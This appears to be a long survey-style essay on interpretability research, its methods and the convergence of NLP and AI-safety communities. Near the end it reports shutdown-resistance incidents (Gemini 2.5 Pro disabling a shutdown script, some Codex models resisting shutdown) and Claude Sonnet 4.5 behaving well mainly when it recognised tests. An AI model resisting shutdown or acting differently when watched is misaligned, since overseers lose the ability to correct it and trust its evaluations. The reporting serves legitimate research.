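Finding a neuron or a trajectory leaves open what the system uses it for. In work from the 1970s and 1980s, the vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply them to factual recall, for instance when a language model completes "The capital of France is":

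| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | Given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), it supplies the missing attribute |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it take? | It raises the scores of attributes linked to the subject and the relation, adds them up and picks the highest |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Certain layers detect a pattern in the input and output information associated with it |

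Suppose "France" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" then has the highest score, with 5 points. Vilas and colleagues also add a fourth level above implementation, for the basic operations that make up the algorithm, such as looking up an entry in a memory.

Vilas and colleagues argue that many interpretability studies find a component that affects the behaviour and call it the mechanism, without saying what the component does. They cite a study of factual recall that found that knowing which layers carry a fact doesn't tell researchers where to edit the model to change it. They suggest that proposing a sequence of steps for recall might have led researchers to a more accurate account of what those layers do. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them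 better only after proposing what steps the circuits might carry out.

One objection is that researchers who start with an algorithm may find only what they expect. Chris Olah's group preferred to start with the smallest parts of a network and work upwards without a theory. Vilas and colleagues reply that people who work this way still choose which parts to examine and which inputs to try, so they have unstated assumptions. Neuroscientists tried the same approach with projects to map all the brain's connections, which one critic said had "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues recommend working from both directions, so that results at one level limit the possible answers at the others.

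The advice comes from neuroscience, where researchers recognise this problem but have not solved it. Vilas and colleagues acknowledge that many brain studies also call something a mechanism after showing only that a region has an effect.

### A microprocessor running video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's standard methods on something people already understood completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I computer used this chip, and Atari's video game system used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this work gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

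The chip's "behaviours" were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which the simulation started but nobody played. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as if it were a neuron firing.

| Method | What looked like a finding | Why it wasn't an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of connections | The transistors fell into several types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
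| Lesions | Some transistors were necessary for only one game | They perform simple functions that aren't specific to any game |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel | Those shown were not directly involved in setting the brightness |
| Average activity by region | Different regions had their own rhythms, like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
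| Prediction of one region's activity from another's | The results suggested which regions influenced each other | Some of the connections were right, but the method missed others |
| Reduction to six underlying signals | Some signals tracked the chip's clock, and one tracked when it read or wrote memory | The chip does use both, but this doesn't show how it processes information |

The lesions are the clearest example. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect on whether the games ran. Removing some of the others stopped only *Donkey Kong*, and a careless researcher could have called these "*Donkey Kong* transistors". But if *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs an addition to start up, removing part of the adder will stop only that game. Testing a fourth game that also needed the addition would show that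 the name was wrong. Treating the attention heads that Alam tested as carriers of bias may have been a similar mistake, since their scores could reflect any mention of a social group.

None of the methods produced anything like the explanation that engineering students learn. In that explanation, the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and may save the result. The part that adds numbers is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

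Jonas and Kording urged caution about generalising from chips to brains, since the two differ in many ways. But they saw little reason to think that the methods would give more meaningful results on a brain. Many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is smaller, has fewer kinds of parts and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. They did call their use of the methods naive, and thought that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game.

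### Selective units that mattered little

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most selective units in a network were also the most important. They switched off units one at a time in three image classifiers and measured how much performance fell. A rank correlation of 1 between selectivity and damage would mean that removing a more selective unit always did more damage. The correlation was 0.095 in a network that recognised handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the third network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

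One weakness of this experiment is that removing a single unit may do no damage if the network contains a duplicate. Another group removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for whole classes, such as "cat". Other researchers found that removing units selective for the angle of an edge, or for linguistic features, did more harm than removing less selective units.

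Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to become selective in the first place, because the network learned its task with those units in place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, avoided this problem by changing how networks were trained. In outline, training minimised

$$\text{error}+\beta\times\text{average selectivity},$$

so with a positive $\beta$, a network paid a price for selective units. The resulting networks did about as well without much selectivity, and sometimes better. Later work complicates this conclusion. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units are important for learning in the first stages of training, so they may help a network develop without being necessary afterwards.

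Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blamed misplaced confidence in selective units on an over-reliance on intuition. They showed how to turn a vague idea into a claim that an experiment could refute:

- **Very weak:** Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- **Weak:** If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This could be false, but such neurons might exist by chance or do nothing useful.
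- **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- **Strong:** Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage.

The strong version compares two competing explanations and specifies which result would favour each. It also distinguishes the damage each explanation predicts from a general loss of accuracy.

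### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a well-designed ablation can leave a component's function unclear. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's *causal relevance* (changing it changes the behaviour) from its *causal role* (the operation it performs). For example, a transistor in the adder is causally relevant to *Donkey Kong*, but its role is to help add numbers.

They illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but if researchers permanently destroy the region, the song eventually recovers. The first experiment alone would suggest that the region produces the song. But sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

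Ablating an attention head in a language model can lead a researcher to underestimate its normal contribution, because later heads may compensate for the loss. This is called the hydra effect, or *self-repair*. Suppose a head adds 5 points to the score of the correct next word. If later heads add 3 points more than usual when it is removed, the score falls by only 2. The amount of compensation varies from one input to another.

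The finch's brain adapts after the damage, whereas the model's weights stay the same and the compensation happens within a single run. This makes self-repair easier to study, because the researcher can remove the head while holding the later heads at their normal activations. The score then falls by 5 instead of 2. Both measurements are correct, since the head normally contributes 5 directly but the model loses only 2 without it. Neither measurement shows what operation the head performs.

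To establish that, she needs a prediction that would be wrong if the head did something else. For example, she might think a head in the screening model copies the length of an employment gap to the place where the model calculates the score. Replacing a four-year gap with a one-year gap in that head's output should then change the gap length recorded at that place, but not the record of the applicant's management experience. If changing the year of the applicant's degree has the same effect, the head probably copies dates of all kinds.

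Hu and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole route from an observation to a mechanism. They argue that researchers should also check that a model uses the information they found, work out how the components depend on one another, and see what stays the same in other networks. Like Vilas and colleagues, they offer an argument rather than an experiment, so their advice has not yet been shown to produce better explanations.

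### Does full access solve the problem?

Interpretability researchers have much better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed the advantages:

- They can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like.
- They know the strength of every connection, while a map of a brain's connections would leave this out.
- They can switch off or edit any part exactly.
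- They can create an input from scratch that strongly activates a chosen neuron, to see what it responds to.
- They can all study the same network, while a neuroscientist eventually loses access to a particular neuron.

Image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in a picture. By Olah's estimate, this leaves only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough for researchers to study individually, compared with roughly 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain.

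Most of these advantages also applied to the microprocessor. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and a complete map of the connections, they could make exact lesions, and anyone could have run the same simulation. The standard methods still did not explain the chip, so full access to a system is not enough to explain it.

The researchers who studied the microprocessor had much less control over its inputs, though. They used only three games, couldn't play them and did not write test programs that isolated a single operation. Olah's approach depends on choosing informative inputs and reading the weights directly. By the microprocessor paper's demanding standard, people understand a part if they could replace it with one they had built themselves. Olah's approach has met this standard at least once, when his colleagues inserted their hand-built curve circuit into a model, but no comparable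 replacement exists for most of a large language model.

Some of the other advantages have limits. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example in which a neuron responds to random visual static, but a program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square instead. When researchers share one network, they can easily check each other's results, but those results may apply only to that network. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that different models can use different components to carry out much the same algorithm. Neuroscientists have to consider such variation from the start, because every animal is different.

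Full access is most valuable for catching mistakes. Lindsay points out that neuroscientists can always blame a puzzling result on brain chemistry or a region they didn't record, but researchers studying an artificial network can't. If a method suggests how the network works, they can immediately test the idea with a new experiment. In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), Lindsay and David Bau proposed using artificial networks to test neuroscience's own methods in this way, calling it "a much-needed test of the abilities of these tools".

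Lindsay prefers to test methods on neural networks rather than microprocessors because networks have more in common with brains. She also thinks it helps that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who know the right answer may unconsciously steer a method towards it, and a method that reveals something unexpected has shown its value. But when the answer is unknown, a successful prediction may fit several explanations. Systems like the microprocessor, whose workings are known, are better for exposing methods that give false results, so it makes sense to test methods on both.

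### From networks back to brains

Lindsay told the 2023 workshop that neuroscience would gain the most from closer ties with AI. "The field that I come from, in my opinion, is not delivering", she said. Olah later gave a keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. The newsletter *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* covered his talk in a section headed "LLMs need YOU!"

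Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose studying brains by applying interpretability methods to *digital twins*, networks trained to imitate an animal's sensory system. Researchers could run more experiments on a twin than any animal could undergo. However, the twin may reproduce the animal's responses through different mechanisms. Olah raised a similar doubt about earlier attempts to use a network as a substitute for a real neuron when designing pictures to excite that neuron. The pictures might contain details that excite the network but don't affect the neuron.

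Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the brain, which needs separate evidence. For example, Dobs's team also trained their network to categorise food. They expected no specialisation, because nobody had reported a food area in the visual cortex, but the network developed separate units for food. Other teams have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in recognising food, though this doesn't show that those areas developed for the same reason as the network's units.

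## Have the communities converged since 2023?

Since 2023, NLP and safety researchers have organised workshops and written surveys together, and have built tests that both groups can use. Many NLP researchers now call their work mechanistic interpretability too. But safety researchers still seem to prefer machine learning conferences to NLP ones, and XAI and FAccT researchers have been much less involved.

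### The 2023 panel and the preprint rule

The organisers of BlackboxNLP made an early attempt to bring the two communities together. Their sixth workshop, held in Singapore on 7 December 2023, included a panel on mechanistic interpretability, and they invited mechanistic researchers to join it. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda conceded there that mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to the general machine learning conferences, but not to the NLP tracks and workshops that dealt with much the same questions. Yonatan Belinkov had also appealed to them online to submit to NLP venues even if they disagreed with other approaches to interpretability.

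On 12 January 2024, five weeks after the panel, the ACL removed one obstacle by adopting a policy that lets authors post and discuss named preprints at any time. Under the old rule, a submission lost its anonymity if its authors posted a version under their own names between a month before the deadline and the end of the review. Reviewers still receive papers without names, and ACL Rolling Review, the association's central reviewing service, gives priority to reviews by people who don't know who wrote the paper.

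If the old rule had been the main obstacle, safety researchers should have started to appear at NLP venues that year. But in their slides from November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe still wrote that mechanistic researchers "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. Ten months is a short time for habits to change, but there is no sign of an influx in later figures either. BlackboxNLP (2023) accepted 29 full papers and 17 shorter abstracts from 66 submissions, and BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers. This is weak evidence, because a workshop can keep its size steady by rejecting more submissions. Safety researchers' topics seem to have reached NLP venues more than the researchers themselves have. One of the 28 papers from 2025 is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which safety researchers had made popular only two years earlier.

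### Workshops at machine learning conferences

The two groups met more often at new workshops. MIT hosted an invitation-only meeting in 2023. In 2024, David Bau of the ROME paper, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and four others organised the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshops. ICML hosted its first workshop on the subject that July.

The organisers of the ICML workshop included Nanda, Atticus Geiger and Lawrence Chan. Geiger had helped develop causal abstraction and Chan causal scrubbing, two methods that had looked like duplicated effort to one reader in 2023. Naomi Saphra sat on the panel, and Chris Olah gave a talk remotely. In their call for papers (ICML, 2024), the organisers admitted that there were "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", with slightly different notation and terms. They also listed the early papers by Vig, Geiger and their colleagues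 alongside ROME as work on activation patching. Nanda had credited the technique to ROME in his 2022 guide.

The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS involved a wider range of researchers. According to NeurIPS, its twelve organisers included Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 test of saliency maps on randomised networks, and Sarah Wiegreffe. The workshop's website lists three keynote speakers: Olah, Sarah Schwettmann of the research organisation Transluce, and Been Kim, who had worked with Adebayo on the 2018 test. Reviewers were also to consider whether others could reproduce a paper's results, according to an email from the workshop (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

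*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by three of the 2026 organisers, reports that submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Two more doublings would bring submissions to about 3,200, roughly as many as ICLR, a major machine learning conference, received in 2022. A field with a venue of that size would have even less need of the ACL's venues.

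The growth is poor evidence that two communities have merged, though. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, accounting for more than a quarter of the increase. One person was first author of six submissions. Arditi and colleagues ran the papers through Pangram, software that detects AI-written text, and found that solo papers and those by people with several submissions looked more AI-written than average. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references were blatantly fabricated. But Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text in more than 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights.

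AI-written text also affected the reviewing, and outside review was one of the main benefits the safety community stood to gain from academic venues. In 2024 almost every review looked human-written. By 2026 Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% in full. For 24 heavily AI-written papers, the organisers could compare a review that looked AI-written with one that looked human-written, and the reviews that looked AI-written gave recommendations that were 1.38 points higher on average. Pangram classifies text by style, so its flags don't show whether a reviewer had read the paper carefully and then asked a chatbot to tidy the prose. One reader suggested separate venues for AI-assisted safety research, which would create a new division in the field.

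Submission counts also don't show that people chose ICML over the ACL. The workshop doesn't formally publish its papers, and in 2024 it accepted work under review elsewhere, so an NLP researcher could submit the same paper to the workshop and to an ACL conference.

### Two joint surveys

Two long surveys are better evidence of collaboration, because their authors come from several communities. They are *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., posted January 2025) and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues.

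| | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 29, of whom 9 list a university | 27, of whom 18 list a university |
| Authors at Anthropic or Google DeepMind | 5 | 1 |
| Earliest work in the opening history | Models that are simple by design, such as decision trees | Minsky and Papert's 1969 study of what networks can represent |
| Where probes appear in that history | Among recent methods | As a line of work that flourished from 2016 to 2019 |
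| What makes research mechanistic | It investigates the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise | It examines the internals and tests causal claims by intervening |

Both lists include people from both communities. Stephen Casper, who had accused the safety community of insularity, signed the first alongside Nanda and three Anthropic researchers. Saphra signed the second, and its senior advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Hassan Sajjad. Sajjad had studied individual neurons in language models with Belinkov before 2020. But the first survey came mostly from companies and safety organisations, the second came mostly from universities, and only two people signed both, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open language models.

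Signing a survey doesn't imply agreement with all of it, either. Apollo Research assembled the first survey for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The survey includes a note that its views may not be those of any individual author.

The surveys credit earlier research very differently. Sharkey and colleagues divide the history of interpretability into three threads: building models that people can follow, explaining single decisions, and explaining how a network solves a whole class of problems. They place mechanistic work in the third thread, and present feature visualisation and a method from computer vision as its early examples. They give the NLP research of 2016 to 2020 no thread of its own, though they cite some of it, including a 2019 paper on neurons and Jain and Wallace's criticism of attention. A newcomer would not learn from this history that NLP researchers had been a community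 with a research programme.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues do describe the first probes, the arguments over attention and the many studies of BERT before they reach the Circuits thread. They also compare circuits with work from the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) from recurrent networks. Someone who started with this survey would learn about work missing from the reading lists of 2022.

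According to the same history, scattered communities "increasingly converged" under the term mechanistic interpretability. The history gives no count to support this, and the people who wrote it had just surveyed the field as a unified one, so they had an interest in its being unified. A sceptic could also say that including work from 1986 in the history of mechanistic interpretability lets the newer community label the older one's results as its own. That seems a little harsh, since the survey names the people who did the work and gives the dates.

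### A common benchmark

Sharing a test is harder than co-authoring a paper, because researchers have to agree on what a good result looks like. In 2025 Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues released MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Belinkov and Bau were co-authors, as was Iván Arcuschin, who later helped run the 2026 workshop. BlackboxNLP then used MIB for its 2025 shared task, a competition in which teams try to improve on the same scores.

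MIB has two parts. In the first, a method has to find the circuit for a task, such as simple arithmetic or completing a sentence with the right name. The scorers replace the activations outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. The formula has the same form as Redwood's score for causal scrubbing. The scorers apply the formula to circuits of many sizes, from a tiny share of the network to all of it, so a method does well if it finds the most important parts first.

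Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole network scores 4 and the fully replaced one scores 0. A circuit with 1% of the connections scores 2, so $F$ is 50%. A larger circuit scores 5, so $F$ is 125%. The larger circuit outscores the whole network, perhaps because it leaves out components that normally suppress the right answer. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so MIB reports two totals. One rewards high values of $F$, which suits a search for the parts that help with the task. The other penalises any distance from 100%, which suits a search for a faithful copy of what the network does. This second total also penalises circuits for leaving out suppressing components, a problem Redwood had warned about.

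In the second part, the benchmark supplies an algorithm, and the method has to find one of its variables in the network's activations. The score is the share of Geiger's interchange interventions in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Methods that learned a direction from labelled examples did best. SAE features did no better than the network's own neurons.

MIB therefore combines a measure much like one from the safety forums with a test from academic NLP, and it evaluates SAEs on the same terms as other methods. It doesn't settle the harder disputes about evidence, because a circuit can score very well even when another circuit would do equally well, and the second part depends on somebody having guessed the right algorithm.

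### Shared software, closed models

The two groups also use each other's software. In 2024 ICML invited work on open tools. Its examples were TransformerLens, which Nanda began in the safety community, and two academic tools, pyvene from Stanford and nnsight from Bau's group at Northeastern University.

With nnsight, a researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or replace. For the screening model, the program might copy the tenth-layer activations from one application into another and report the new score. If the model is too large for her computer, she can send the program to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF runs the experiment on large open models hosted on shared hardware and returns the results, so students can patch models that their universities can't afford to run.

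This works only for models whose weights are public. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet on NDIF, so the results that attract the most attention are often the hardest for outsiders to check. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that work from Anthropic tended to set the agenda, and gave the rush of papers on sparse autoencoders as an example. Laboratories still issue important results without peer review. In their chart of the field, Barez and colleagues print formally published work in orange and unreviewed work in green, so readers can see how much each topic depends on unreviewed results.

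### One name, several meanings

Researchers agree more on the term "mechanistic interpretability" than on its meaning. A probe that reads the same concept across many inputs would count as mechanistic for Sharkey and colleagues, who include probes in their third thread, but for Barez and colleagues it would count only after someone had used the direction it found to intervene. Geva and Biderman co-authored both definitions. The 2026 survey also warns that researchers still use "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. It mostly leaves out causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues consider the foundation of the whole field, because covering it would need a different theoretical framework.

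The newer disagreements don't follow the old boundary between the communities. Barez and colleagues sort current research by its goals into six orientations. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 workshop around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, in which people from the safety community take both sides.

### Why did NLP researchers adopt the label?

The label "mechanistic interpretability" attracted students and funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe jokingly add free pizza, referring to student societies at elite universities where members discuss existential risk and interpretability over a meal. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noticed that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who called the same research "analysis of neural language models" might attract fewer of them. Saphra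 and Wiegreffe also say that some researchers adopted the term to signal that they were engaging with the new community's work.

The other possibility is that NLP researchers thought the label was accurate, since many of them had been intervening on activations for years.

Incentives explain the timing better than agreement does. NLP researchers' methods already fitted the word "mechanistic" in 2020, but they adopted it widely only after the safety community had grown large and well funded. One survey changed "causal interpretability" to "mechanistic interpretability" in its subtitle between 2024 and 2026, which is a small example, although its authors may simply have wanted more readers to find it. Agreement explains why the change was easy, since a researcher who already used activation patching could adopt the new name without changing any experiments. None of this evidence is very strong,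 because it comes from a few people's observations. Saphra and Wiegreffe asked the audience at their BlackboxNLP talk to raise their hands for each community. A proper survey, with a question about reasons, would be more informative.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also pointed out in 2024 that the safety community might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and move some of its money elsewhere. That would show which researchers kept using the label, but it hasn't happened so far. Although Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse engineering in 2025, workshop submissions more than doubled in the seven months between the last two editions.

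### XAI and FAccT

The links with XAI depend on a few individuals, most clearly Adebayo and Kim, and some smaller meetings. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025), at ICML, put a poster on probes for detecting deception in the same session as one on correcting the human-specified concepts inside a model, a topic closer to XAI. Gabriele Dominici, who worked on the second poster, later co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues. But that survey only briefly covers SHAP and LIME, two of the best-known XAI methods, because they score inputs and don't examine the computation between input and output. In *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, a page on the charity funding platform Manifund, the workshop's organisers were blunter, promising analyses that would go beyond "traditional XAI methods".

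FAccT's concerns are harder to find. The 2024 call from ICML suggested studying jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy, but not discrimination or the right to contest a decision. It used "fair" only to describe comparisons between methods. At NeurIPS in 2025, a workshop on bringing machine learning research closer to regulation ran at the same time as the one on mechanistic interpretability. According to NeurIPS, the two had no organisers in common.

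## Should interpretability be judged by understanding or by usefulness?

The debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability resembles one that XAI researchers began in the 2010s. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that people called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He distinguished transparency, where people can understand how a model works, from post-hoc explanations of its decisions. Transparency itself has more than one meaning. People can see the effect of each variable in a scoring formula with 10,000 variables, but nobody could work through the whole calculation in their head.

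A year later, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim asked how to tell whether an explanation is any good. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), they warned that without clear criteria researchers might favour methods that merely seemed intuitive. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which the screening model can illustrate:

| Level | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
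| Application-grounded | Real users | The real task | Do recruiters judge applications better with the explanations than without them? |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers | A simplified task | Can people who read the explanation predict the model's score? |
| Functionally-grounded | None | A formal measure | How many rules does the explanation contain? |

Tests with real users are the most convincing and the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate once studies with people had validated the measure. For example, counting the rules proves little if nobody knows whether recruiters do better with three rules than with thirty.

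Safety researchers later had the same trouble with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They judged SAEs largely by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a network's activations, both measures of the third kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team regretted relying on these measures in 2024. The team could reduce the reconstruction error but didn't know how small it had to be, or what a given error implied about an SAE's usefulness. It learned much more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, including those where simpler methods worked better.

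### Proxy tasks

Since giving up complete reverse engineering, the DeepMind team has aimed to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, go well. Its members can't study such systems yet, so they recommend that a project have both a *North Star*, which is a goal for future systems, and a *proxy task*, which researchers can measure now. For example, the North Star might be to stop models from behaving differently during tests. The proxy task might then be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

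A proxy task can be a benchmark, a prediction about what an intervention will do, or an exercise like the one Marks and his colleagues ran, in which groups looked for a model's hidden aim. A project can also start from curiosity, but the team tries to limit free exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the findings.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't examine the model's internals. For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Its written reasoning before acting suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that the shutdown did, it always complied, so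 they investigated no further. Palisade Research later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown despite this instruction.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had explained his change of view to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2025. The interview summary describes this as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, its deception could be in the remaining 10%. Nanda agreed that interpretability could not guarantee that a model was honest, but said no other kind of safety research could either. He thought a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would still be extremely helpful.

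### Complete understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. Barez and colleagues describe the safety argument for this approach, which is that a partial explanation can't rule out a hidden fault in the part it leaves out. They also report that Gao accepts that current methods fall far short. He proposes measuring whether descriptions of features are faithful and whether circuits are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, starting with loose measures and tightening them as the methods improve.

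One way to make the goal easier is to build networks that people can understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training networks with few connections. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small circuits that were understandable and sufficient to produce the behaviour. They called the work "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged that explaining the complex behaviour of the most powerful models was still a long way off.

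In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably detect problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give interpretability more time.

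He admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3% of the total.

Amodei and Nanda both worried that time was short. Amodei wanted interpretability research to go faster, whereas Nanda put more emphasis on using incomplete tools. Their positions are compatible because a scan could detect most problems without explaining the whole network. Amodei said that interpretability was not all-or-nothing.

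### Actionability

In May 2026 a mostly academic group that included Saphra and Wiegreffe proposed a broader test of usefulness. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate it on two dimensions:

- **Concreteness:** how precisely the researchers say what someone should do.
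- **Validation:** how good the evidence is that doing it helps.

The claim "This may help make hiring fairer" is vague and largely untested. "Remove this direction at layer 10" is concrete, but it still needs a test showing that the change makes the hiring model fairer without making it worse at screening applicants.

Research can score low and still lead to something useful. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain transformer layers as a kind of memory that looks up stored information. They didn't recommend a specific action, but others later used the idea to edit facts in models. One example that scores high on both dimensions is a chess study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

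Orgad and colleagues think interpretability has a particular advantage in five domains:

- faults that larger models still have, such as hallucinations and bias
- alignment, where people need to know what a model is trying to achieve
- targeted repairs that don't require retraining
- the design of new types of model
- the translation of internal signals into concepts that users, such as radiologists, can act on.

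They also cite successes from outside these headings. A robotics group estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the data. But they acknowledge that such cases are a small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them not actionable enough.

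This standard overlaps with DeepMind's but doesn't always give the same answer:

| Result | Does it count for DeepMind's team? | Is it actionable? |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention that improves a safety audit | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation that helps a radiologist decide when to trust a model | Not by itself | Yes |
| Research on induction heads that influenced Mamba, an efficient type of language model | Not by itself | Yes |
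| A correct prediction about what an intervention will do | Yes, if the question matters for future AI | Not until someone uses it for another purpose |

The third row shows the clearest conflict. Orgad and colleagues list Mamba as a success, while some safety researchers would worry that interpretability had made AI more capable without making it safer.

### One steering vector

DeepMind's team and Orgad and colleagues both cite Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, and the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less aware of the tests. Misbehaviour then rose to about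 8%.

Google DeepMind's team treats this as a success for partial understanding. Nobody fully understood what was happening inside the model, but the intervention partly repaired a broken test. The intervention is also actionable, because researchers specified exactly what to do and used it in a real audit. Orgad and colleagues would also ask for evidence that it beats simpler methods, works in other settings and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

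The 8% is also hard to interpret without knowing why the vector works. Suppose it combines two directions, $v=e+g$, where $e$ represents "this is a test" and $g$ represents an inclination to behave well. Subtracting it with strength $c$ gives

$$h' = h-cv = h-ce-cg.$$

The intervention would then make the model less aware of the test and also less inclined to behave well, so some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect rather than something the model had been hiding. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility but doesn't think it explains the result.

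A researcher could try the method on a model trained to recognise tests but to behave well whether or not it is being tested. If subtracting the vector made that model misbehave, the 8% would be less convincing. This matters for the decision to release Claude, because the 8% would be a reason for concern if it came from a hidden tendency to misbehave, but not if it was a side effect of the audit.

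### Will it work elsewhere?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that success on a proxy task doesn't show when a method will generalise. The success may have several explanations, and researchers have to rule out those that predict failure on the real goal before drawing a wider conclusion. For example, if every test used to find a steering vector is also a fictional scenario, the vector may represent fiction instead of testing. A better score on the same kind of example wouldn't settle this. Researchers would need realistic tests and fictional scenarios that aren't tests.

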